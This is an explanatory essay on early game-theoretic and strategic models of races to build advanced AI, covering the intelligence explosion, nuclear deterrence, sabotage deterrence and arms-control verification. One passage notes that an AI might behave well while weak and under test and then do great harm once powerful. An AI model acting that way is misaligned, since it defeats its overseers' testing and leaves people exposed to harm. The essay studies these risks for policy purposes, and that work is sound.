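# Early models of races to build advanced AI, 2009 to 2013

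## Background: who wrote about AI races, and what they took as given

An AI race is a contest between companies, states or research teams to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Between 2009 and 2013, a small group of researchers in California and Oxford studied an extreme case, in which the prize is a machine that does AI research better than people can and can therefore improve itself. They repeatedly asked how competition between several projects capable of building such a machine would affect safety, and who would hold power when the race was over.

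A race can make AI development less safe because precautions take time, and a team that takes them may lose to a team that does not. It could also concentrate power, because the winner's machine might keep improving while the others were still unfinished, and a small research lead might then grow into one that nobody could close. Shulman (2011), writing with Stuart Armstrong, granted that drones had taken on a much larger part in combat, but thought the main threat of an AI arms race was the chance that small differences in research progress would produce enormous military differences.

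### Two small institutes

Most of these people worked at one of two organisations. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) claimed that no other organisation was devoted to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and that about 1,000 people attended the institute's yearly conference.

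The institute was nonetheless tiny. Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff early that year and noted that it had four full-time employees, some fellows working largely for room and board, and spending of around $500,000 a year. Of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised over the past year, $250,000 came from one donor, the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's premises but doubted that it had the right team, and suspected that the people best placed to judge its arguments were more or less ignoring them. The staff answered that they were trying to publish in academic journals and had given that job to Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman.

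They also told Karnofsky that their mission was to see a "Friendly AI" built before an unfriendly one. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. The staff hoped to assemble a team for such a project one day, which would have made the institute an entrant in the race its researchers were analysing. Because of this mission, they were also wary of publishing anything that might help others build general AI.

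The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the other organisation, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford University in 2005. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. FHI focused first on the ethics of human enhancement. Its focus shifted to AI around 2011, after a chapter that Bostrom was writing for a book on existential risk grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 to work on AI safety. It closed in April 2024. By then, according to FHI's own account, leading AI labs and government agencies had taken up subjects that had once barely survived in one philosophy department.

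Shulman wrote or co-wrote all four of the papers from these years that bear most directly on races, including one with Bostrom and Armstrong and another with Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg. The group's chief critic, the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University, was himself a research associate of FHI. He argued with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, which had begun as a group blog connected with the institute. A handful of people who shared blogs, conferences and co-authors thus produced this whole literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

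### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The underlying idea came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on breaking German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*,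 complains that later writers nearly always drop this condition.

For an intelligence explosion to happen, a good designer must be able to build a better one, and the improvements must also stay reasonably large. If each round yields much less than the one before, the process stalls. Nearly fifty years after Good made his argument, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still found very little formal work on whether the improvements would stay large enough. Good's argument also leaves open how long the explosion would take, and whether it would happen inside one project or across many at once. Those gaps matter a great deal for a race, because the leading project gains very little if all the projects improve together.

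In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one intelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. But Good was not much worried about the first two appearing in America and Russia. Good thought they would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to join into a single machine, a prediction that assumes a lot about their goals. Good's guessed date for all this was 1978.

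Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This was already an argument about races, but it is unlikely to have prompted the papers that came a decade later. Barrat, who later got the note from Good's assistant, thinks that probably only the assistant knew it existed.

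### Minds that run as software

The later authors thought about software in particular, which has properties that brains lack. Salamon (2011) gave several reasons to expect rapid progress once AI reached human level. One is that a software mind thinks faster on faster hardware. Another is that people can copy it. A project that built one capable machine researcher could run as many copies as its computers would hold, without the twenty years of schooling that each human researcher needs.

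Whole brain emulation was the most concrete version of this. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) described scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on a computer. If the model is faithful enough, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain. The approach is appealing because nobody has to understand how a brain produces intelligence. A complete record of the parts, together with the local rules by which their states change, ought to be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom said the technology was only theoretical and called their roadmap a first draft.

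Emulations mattered to the debate about races because they gave both sides something definite to reason about. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, considered groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but they might also make worldwide coordination easier. Hanson had already modelled an economy of emulated workers in 1998 and concluded, as Yudkowsky reports, that it would double in size roughly every few months. Hanson, the critic, therefore also expected upheaval, but he doubted that a single project would pull far ahead of the rest.

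### Singletons

A race that one project wins outright could end in what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), based on informal remarks from 2002, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody else was strong enough to thwart, or even a moral code that enough people enforced on one another.

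Calling something a singleton doesn't imply that it is good. In Bostrom's note, a singleton could prevent dangerous arms races, because it can solve coordination problems that may defeat a world of separate powers. A race could also produce a singleton, if an agency with a decisive lead in AI used its technology to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom acknowledged that when one state among many turns bad, others may overtake it or its people may leave, but that neither remedy works if there is only one power. He still thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

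### A race as a game

The formal models of AI races used game theory, which deals with situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. The outcome may be one that none of the players intended, according to the opening definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. The central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

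Take two equally skilled teams, each of which decides to be careful or hasty. The first to finish gets a prize worth 100. Two careful teams have even chances of finishing first, and so do two hasty ones, but a hasty team always beats a careful one. This is the safety-speed trade-off, the assumption that precautions slow a project down. A hasty winner has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, which leaves everybody with 0. A team that loses the race also gets 0. On average, then, a team can expect the following:

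| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 |
| Hasty | 80 | 40 |

Each team has a higher expected payoff if it hurries, whatever the other team does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to hurry. Each team's expected payoff is then 40, compared with 50 if both were careful, and there is a 20 percent risk of a disaster that neither team wants.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. In this version, a losing team gets nothing even when the rival's machine is perfectly safe. Suppose instead that each team values a rival's safe machine at 80. Two careful teams now expect 90 each, and either would drop to 80 by switching to haste, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual haste remains one as well, because each hasty team expects 72 and would get only 64 by turning careful alone. Two teams that distrusted each other could still both choose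 haste.

### The texts in order

- Late 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky argue online over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, with guest posts by Shulman and James Miller. The exchange fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
- 2009: Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, asks how far the history of nuclear weapons is a guide to controlling intelligent software.
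- October 2010: Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, consider what follows if software, and not hardware, is what holds AI back. Sandberg gave the gist in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).
- 2011: Shulman and Armstrong explain why an AI arms race may be winner-take-all, meaning that the first to finish gains all or nearly all of what is at stake.
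- 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate again, this time in person, at the trading firm Jane Street.
- 2013: Yudkowsky restates the case for an explosion as a technical report and asks for models that historical evidence could refute.
- 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman publish *Racing to the Precipice*, an FHI technical report that finds the Nash equilibrium of a race between AI teams. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, a short notice, it had appeared in the journal *AI & Society* by July 2015.

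### What machines could do at the time

None of these authors had an advanced AI to study, because the AI of 2009 to 2013 did narrow jobs. Barrat lists speech and handwriting recognition, financial modelling, credit approval and robot control as uses for neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and in 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the leading contest for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. No program could talk sensibly about any subject a person raised, or carry out research from start to finish, let alone design its own successor. Good had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which has proved more accurate than the guess of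 1978.

There were not many competitors either. DeepMind was a new company when Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. Even if there had been a dozen serious contenders, nobody could have ranked them with any confidence, because AI offered no clear measure of how far away success was, as Sandberg and Bostrom had remarked in 2008. The leads described in the papers, of months or a technological generation, are assumptions rather than observations.

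## How a lead of months could upset the balance between nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons protect weak states from strong ones. A country that could still destroy some of an attacker's cities after absorbing the first blow has what strategists call a second-strike capability, and it is dangerous to invade however small its army. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong asked whether a lead of months in AI could take that protection away. They thought it might, and their argument runs in four steps:

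1. AI weapons as such do not upset deterrence. A state slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack, or defend itself, with older weapons, including nuclear ones.
2. An intelligence explosion would greatly speed up the development of new military capabilities of every kind. A state might therefore launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and then set off the explosion.
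3. A rival only months behind by the calendar could then be many technological generations behind, until it had an intelligence explosion of its own.
4. A gap of many generations is much more likely than a gap of one to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

They concluded that if the speed-up were large, the leader could turn its head start into a monopoly on both the technology and military power. States that distrusted one another would have strong reasons to push their research hard and to keep any system capable of an intelligence explosion under government control.

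### Turning months into generations

The amount of ordinary research a leader can do during its lead is the length of the lead multiplied by the speed-up. Suppose an intelligence explosion makes research run 20 times faster, and the rival's explosion begins six months after the leader's. In those six months the leader does ten years of ordinary research, while the rival does half a year. If the speed-up is only 2 and the lead is one month, the leader does two months of research while the rival does one, which is too small an advantage for disarming a nuclear power.

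The table gives the amount of ordinary progress the leader makes before the rival's own explosion begins.

| Speed-up | Rival one month behind | Rival six months behind | Rival two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| 10 times | 10 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| 20 times | 20 months | 10 years | 40 years |

Once the rival's research speeds up by the same factor, the gap stops growing but doesn't close. The gap would keep growing if the leader's speed-up were still rising, which depends on how well AI systems can improve themselves.

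The number of generations in these years depends on the weapon. If each generation takes five years of ordinary research, ten years is only two generations, hardly "many". Ten generations would take 50 years of progress, so a leader with a six-month lead would need to speed up research 100 times. Shulman and Armstrong's extended abstract gives no figure for the speed-up, but a common figure today is tenfold. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a decade of AI development in a single year. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreed slowdown. At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress, or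 about one generation, and Shulman and Armstrong themselves thought a gap of that kind was unlikely to be decisive.

### What the nuclear tests show

Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first five nuclear powers to judge how long the lag might be. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union needed four years even though its spies had thoroughly infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Britain needed seven, despite having formally taken part in the project. With a 20-fold speed-up, a four-year lead would be equivalent to 80 years at the normal pace.

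These dates show that a state can trail the leader by years despite strong motives and inside information, but they prove little else. The date of a country's first bomb test is a poor measure of how far behind it was, since France and China began serious weapons programmes only in the 1950s. The Soviet Union is the one clear case of a close rival racing to catch up, and nobody knows how much longer it would have needed without its spies.

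Bomb-makers also had to produce rare nuclear material in huge plants. AI research, as Shulman and Armstrong noted in discussing arms control, needs only skilled people and computing hardware. For that reason, the lags in AI ought to be shorter. But hardware has since become a bigger obstacle than it looked in 2011. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) puts the cost of equipping a leading project in the billions of dollars and describes the supply chain for the best chips as fragile. Software, however, is far easier for spies to steal than a plutonium plant.

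The United States had the bomb to itself for four years but did not use that lead to stop the Soviet Union from building one. Shulman and Armstrong argued that keeping a monopoly after an intelligence explosion would take much less money and cause far fewer deaths than it would have between 1945 and 1949. That may be so, but it assumes that the leader has by then turned its research into weapons.

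### Factories, trials and training

The political scientist James Fearon disputes that assumption in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers that the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Fearon argues that even if an AGI had a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, somebody would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions of design and production, on which parts of an organisation will disagree. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the swarm.

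Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, four for research and design and six for building, testing and training. If AI makes research and design 20 times faster but leaves the rest unchanged, the weapon takes 6.2 years, making the whole process 1.6 times faster. A rival six months behind would have its own intelligence explosion more than five years before the leader's first new weapon was ready.

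Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that armed forces and economies will need more than a few years to absorb AGI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise expects the benefits to come unevenly, because people must validate discoveries and manufacture goods, and because fields such as biology are too complicated to master quickly through intelligence alone.

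Much of the money spent on a weapon pays for intellectual work. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. AI could do most of that work. Components may also get cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without advances in robotics.

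The companies' accounts alone don't support a tenfold cut in costs. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the remaining costs would still be 31 percent of the total at one company and about half at the other, a two- or threefold reduction. The rest of the cut would have to come from production, where costs include materials and the wages of welders and technicians. Lowering the cost of a satellite also wouldn't necessarily make it quicker to build.

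Unlike physical weapons, a finished cyberweapon needs no factory. RAND's Jim Mitre told the US Senate in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). He gave the example of a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim could not retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. The 2011 argument is strongest in this case, but a victim that has lost its cyberweapons may still have its missiles. Fearon expects nuclear states to isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks as the threat grows. Fearon also thinks that any disruption of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

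### Could the leader find every submarine?

Shulman and Armstrong say that a gap of many generations is more likely than a gap of one to permit safe disarmament. This could be true even if safe disarmament were very unlikely in both cases. North Korea is an awkward example for them. The United States is far ahead of it in almost every military technology and has thousands more warheads. Yet Fearon points out that these advantages have given Washington no noticeable ability to make the Kim government give up its weapons programme, and no safe way to invade.

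To escape retaliation, an attacker must destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of those that survive. Fearon doubts that AGI could do either. The attacker would have to hit several submarines, launchers that move by road, airborne bombers and hidden warheads simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could fully rehearse.

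If an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, its chance of destroying them all is about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent for each target, that chance rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that something survives to hit a city.

Pimpale thinks such obstacles have held because overcoming them was too expensive, and that AI could change this. The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to counter a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to add missiles faster than the defender can add interceptors. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard's missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the advantage. A leader in that position could put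 tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to stop the missiles its first strike missed, so the strike would no longer have to destroy all of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, among the superweapons that a lead in AI might bring. According to Pimpale, satellite radar can in some conditions pick up the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Laser instruments in orbit could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Both methods give only temporary sightings, so underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine. The same radar satellites could also search for mobile launchers on land. Because modern missiles are so accurate, the attacker could use small warheads with little fallout. Pimpale estimates that this might reduce deaths from millions to tens of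 thousands, which could weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Several of Fearon's countermeasures look cheap by comparison. A colleague, Andrew Lim, suggested that the nuclear powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy forces could not hunt them. Decoys would add more targets to track. A frightened state might also smuggle small nuclear devices, which interceptors in orbit could not stop, into its rival's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

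Fearon also objects that the discussion becomes pointless if AGI can be credited with any power that physics allows, since one can then imagine a way around any defence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason not to rule anything out, but to disarm its rival "safely", the leader must also know beforehand that the strike will work, and Fearon's point about rehearsal applies even to a very clever planner. Pimpale's scheme needs large fleets of satellites, interceptors and underwater drones, which would take years to build. It is therefore much better support for the claim that a long lead in AI endangers deterrence than for the claim that a lead of months does.

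### Would a rival wait?

A programme of that size would be hard to hide, and the lagging state could act before the programme was finished. It might build more missiles and submarines, or keep them on higher alert. It might also target the AI projects. Shulman and Armstrong expected a worried state to race harder, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to turn to sabotage and propose a system of deterrence based on that threat.

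"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They would start with spying and covert interference, such as spoiling a model's training, and could go on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to make the bid. The paper's nuclear precedents include American discussions about crippling China's bomb programme before it produced a weapon.

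MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM the rival strikes first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM with the efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They argue that AI projects are currently easy to sabotage because most laboratories have lax security and the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground.

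However, a state can only sabotage a bid for dominance that it notices, and in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that states would notice. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and leave nothing to photograph. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model built with much less money and equipment than its American competitors. Progress could also come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying also makes matters worse, because a rival can't tell whether an agent is checking on its progress or stealing its work.

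Misjudging a rival's progress in either direction could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistakes this for a sprint towards superintelligence and attacks. Alternatively, it misses a new model design until it is too late. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes a mistaken attack more likely. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which an attack would be warranted. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

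Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that agreed inspections could improve visibility. They also say that a rival should not cross the line into AI research with no human involvement. Critics, including Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had doubted that either country could get decisively ahead when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could make such a lead decisive, repeating the 2011 argument. They are right that the race would be dangerous without MAIM, but an announced policy of striking on uncertain evidence would give each government a new reason to fear a surprise attack.

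The proposal also depends on timing. If an intelligence explosion took days or weeks, as MIRI's David Abecassis thinks it could, sabotage would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the step from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. But if factories and trials then delay the weapons for several more years, as Fearon expects, a rival has less reason to attack, because it could use the time to protect its own nuclear forces.

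Governments may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could and then put the technology to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Rendall and colleagues think many politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that clear signs of an intelligence explosion could lead a government to take such a risk again.

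Leaders' beliefs could therefore matter more than whether Shulman and Armstrong were right. A government that expects the first AGI to bring its owner an overwhelming and lasting advantage has a motive for preventive war even if the expectation is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see a race driven by this expectation as a serious danger to the United States. They would rather make the country's AI industry hard to cripple and counter new weapons as they appear. Mazarr judges that neither Washington nor Beijing has so far acted as though a decisive moment were close. According to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr thinks this could change if a single, profound threshold came into view.

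## Why AI would be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons

If governments could agree not to race, none of them would have to choose between sabotaging a rival and falling behind it. By 2009 several authors had called for regulation to slow AI research, to allow time to make intelligent machines safe and broadly beneficial. Others who expected an intelligence explosion replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and a country that restricted research would lose it to one that did not. Some of them pointed to past failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

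Shulman took up this reply in "Arms control and intelligence explosions", which discusses how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion might leave people no time to deliberate about the process or supervise it, so an agreement would have to be working before the explosion began. On secrecy, the essayist Brian Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) refers readers to Shulman's paper for the point that private developers will find it harder to keep their work secret as government surveillance improves.

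The record of controlling nuclear weapons is also less discouraging than those who cited it implied. More than eighty years after the first test, nine states have nuclear weapons, although many others could have built them. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong compared AI with nuclear weapons in more detail and concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI, but would find it harder.

### A danger that begins with development

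Other states don't welcome a new nuclear power, but they can tolerate one. Deterrence restrains the newcomer, established nuclear powers protect their allies, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But AI capable of an intelligence explosion would be a threat as soon as somebody developed it. It might cause a catastrophe by accident or give its owner enough military power to disarm even a nuclear rival.

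The accident risk creates a collective action problem, because the country that finishes first gets most of the benefit of hurrying, while everyone shares the risk. Suppose that skipping a round of safety tests adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people. This would add 80 million expected deaths. An American government that considered only its own 340 million people would count 3.4 million, and would accept the risk for a much smaller advantage than the world as a whole should.

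Even 3.4 million deaths would be an enormous loss, and a government that believed the estimate would probably run the tests, but governments may not believe it. Shulman and Armstrong expected the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, to be more likely to take the lead. If five governments honestly put the risk at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, the government with the 1 percent estimate has the least reason to slow down, and its estimate may be far too low.

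They also explained why caution would slow development. Giving an AI more computing power speeds up its research, but people can then no longer follow its work in detail. An AI that makes decisions that fast needs very general ways of deciding, which make its behaviour harder to predict. Testing may not show whether a system is safe, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and better defences. A system might therefore behave well while it was weak and under test, then do great harm once it was powerful.

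Shulman and Armstrong thought it "very probable" that people could avoid these dangers if they had plenty of time and one careful, centralised effort, since they could abandon a risky approach and look for a safer one. Much of the case for a treaty depends on this optimism. If nobody can make such systems safe even with decades of work, a treaty that slows development only postpones the disaster, and preventing it would take a permanent ban. If safety turns out to be easy, there is less reason to delay the work.

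### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In one case from the nuclear age, scientists did worry that a weapons project might kill everyone by accident. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and the project went ahead. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller confirmed the result in a more formal analysis in 1946. Shulman and Armstrong remark that this analysis came after the first tests, so it could not have prevented a disaster if the earlier calculations had been wrong.

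They thought this episode provided little evidence of how leaders would behave in an AI race. The Manhattan Project's scientists reported almost no risk, so its leaders never had to choose whether to give up a decisive military advantage for the sake of humanity.

The episode is slightly more informative about procedure, and the precedent isn't reassuring. A secret wartime project relied on an informal check by its own members on a question that affected everyone alive. But the physicists could compare the energy that a reaction in the air would release with the energy it would lose, and they found a wide margin of safety. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an AI will remain safe after it has redesigned itself many times. Experts in an AI race would therefore probably disagree, and a government in a hurry could pick the ones it preferred.

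### What an inspector would have to find

AI research is dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. Shulman and Armstrong believed that the economic and humanitarian gains from each small advance far outweighed its immediate drawbacks. It would be very hard to persuade voters to give up these gains to reduce the risk of a distant and unfamiliar event. Superhuman AI could bring still greater benefits, including better health and help with climate change. They concluded that an outright ban would need strong evidence of a very high risk in the near term. They saw more promise in an agreement to develop AI more slowly, with strict precautions and a share of the benefits for every power.

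Such an agreement would still need verification, meaning checks that the parties are keeping their promises. Nuclear inspectors can look for the rare materials and large plants that a bomb requires, but in 2011 Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research had no such telltale inputs. Verification would therefore take "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every participating country.

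Other governments can still punish a state that has secretly built a nuclear bomb. North Korea has been under United Nations sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006. The sanctions have not disarmed it, but they have hurt its economy. By contrast, a state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore any later sanctions, so inspectors would have to catch it before it succeeded.

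Suppose that a state would gain ten times as much from cheating successfully as it would lose from being punished for a failed attempt, and that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*. The state gains on average by cheating whenever 10 × (1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, so inspectors need at least a 91 percent chance of catching it to remove the incentive. If the gain is a hundred times the loss, they need about 99 percent. This leaves out the accident risk, which gives a state some reason to hold back even if it could cheat successfully, but only if its government takes that risk seriously.

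### Early AI as the enforcer

Shulman and Armstrong saw a possible way round these barriers. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules, giving the world a chance to "go slow" on the later and more dangerous steps.

This could work, but the enforcer would already have won the race. The other states could no longer resist it, so they would have to accept its rules and could not make it follow them itself. Shulman and Armstrong recognised that a country with a monopoly on an intelligence explosion could make its position permanent, and they named lasting totalitarianism as a possible result. States that foresaw this would still have the same reasons to race. The plan also does nothing about accidents in the first stage, when several projects are still hurrying to build the system that will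 later enforce caution.

Monitoring might not require such dominance. Two rivals could jointly build an AI inspector, let it examine each other's computers, and allow it to report only whether the owner had broken the rules. Each side could then submit to a thorough inspection without giving away its secrets. Both would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector and that it would report honestly, which is close to the problem of building a safe AI. But an inspector of modest ability might be good enough, and it could start work before anyone had a decisive lead. Governments would still have to decide what to do about a violation.

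### Pessimists and a cautious optimist

The law professor John McGinnis thought global control of AI was unrealistic. In "Accelerating AI" (2010), which the Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes, he said an agreement on AI-driven weapons would meet "the same insuperable obstacles nuclear disarmament has faced". He argued that such weapons bring a country strength and prestige, and that international institutions cannot verify a ban on making them. He wanted the American government to support research on Friendly AI instead.

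Nuclear disarmament has failed, but treaties did help to cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is better than McGinnis's comparison suggests. An agreement to slow AI, however, would have to hold back a technology rather than reduce the number of weapons. Tomasik's essay cites Ted Greenwood, who found in 1986 that no arms agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue while the agreement lasted. The SALT II treaty may have held back the Soviet Union in one area, by limiting how many separately aimed warheads its existing missiles could carry. In 1987 Greenwood called the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, more significant, but it too only ended one use of a known technology.

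The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, and asked whether the US government might try to prevent it. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Shulman had set out to answer this argument in 2009.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik was slightly more hopeful, noting successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Biological weapons are the closest case to AI, because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons, but the ban on them gives little reason to trust signatories. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

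Tomasik thought governments would probably take over AI development, so relations between them mattered a great deal. Tomasik expected better verification, trade, stronger international institutions and less nationalism to help, and observed that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. In the long run, the best hope might be a world government with a monopoly on military research, since the United States has no arms race with itself. Tomasik did not rely on this and wanted arms control that could work between separate states. The forecast of a government takeover has been the essay's least accurate so far, because private companies still ran the leading American projects in 2026.

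A friend warned Tomasik that writing about AI arms races might start one early. Tomasik took the worry seriously but thought the danger was small, because popular films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar. Tomasik also argued that governments could hardly design verification for a technology they had never thought about, and that they would be less likely to panic if they had decades to prepare. This last reason is weaker now, because governments have much less time than Tomasik supposed.

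### Counting chips

Training the most capable models now takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and few companies can make the best chips. For the largest projects, inspectors could track these chips much as nuclear inspectors track enriched uranium. Shulman and Armstrong's claim that inspectors would have no scarce material to track is therefore out of date.

Current proposals make use of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances in AI but keep today's safe applications. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

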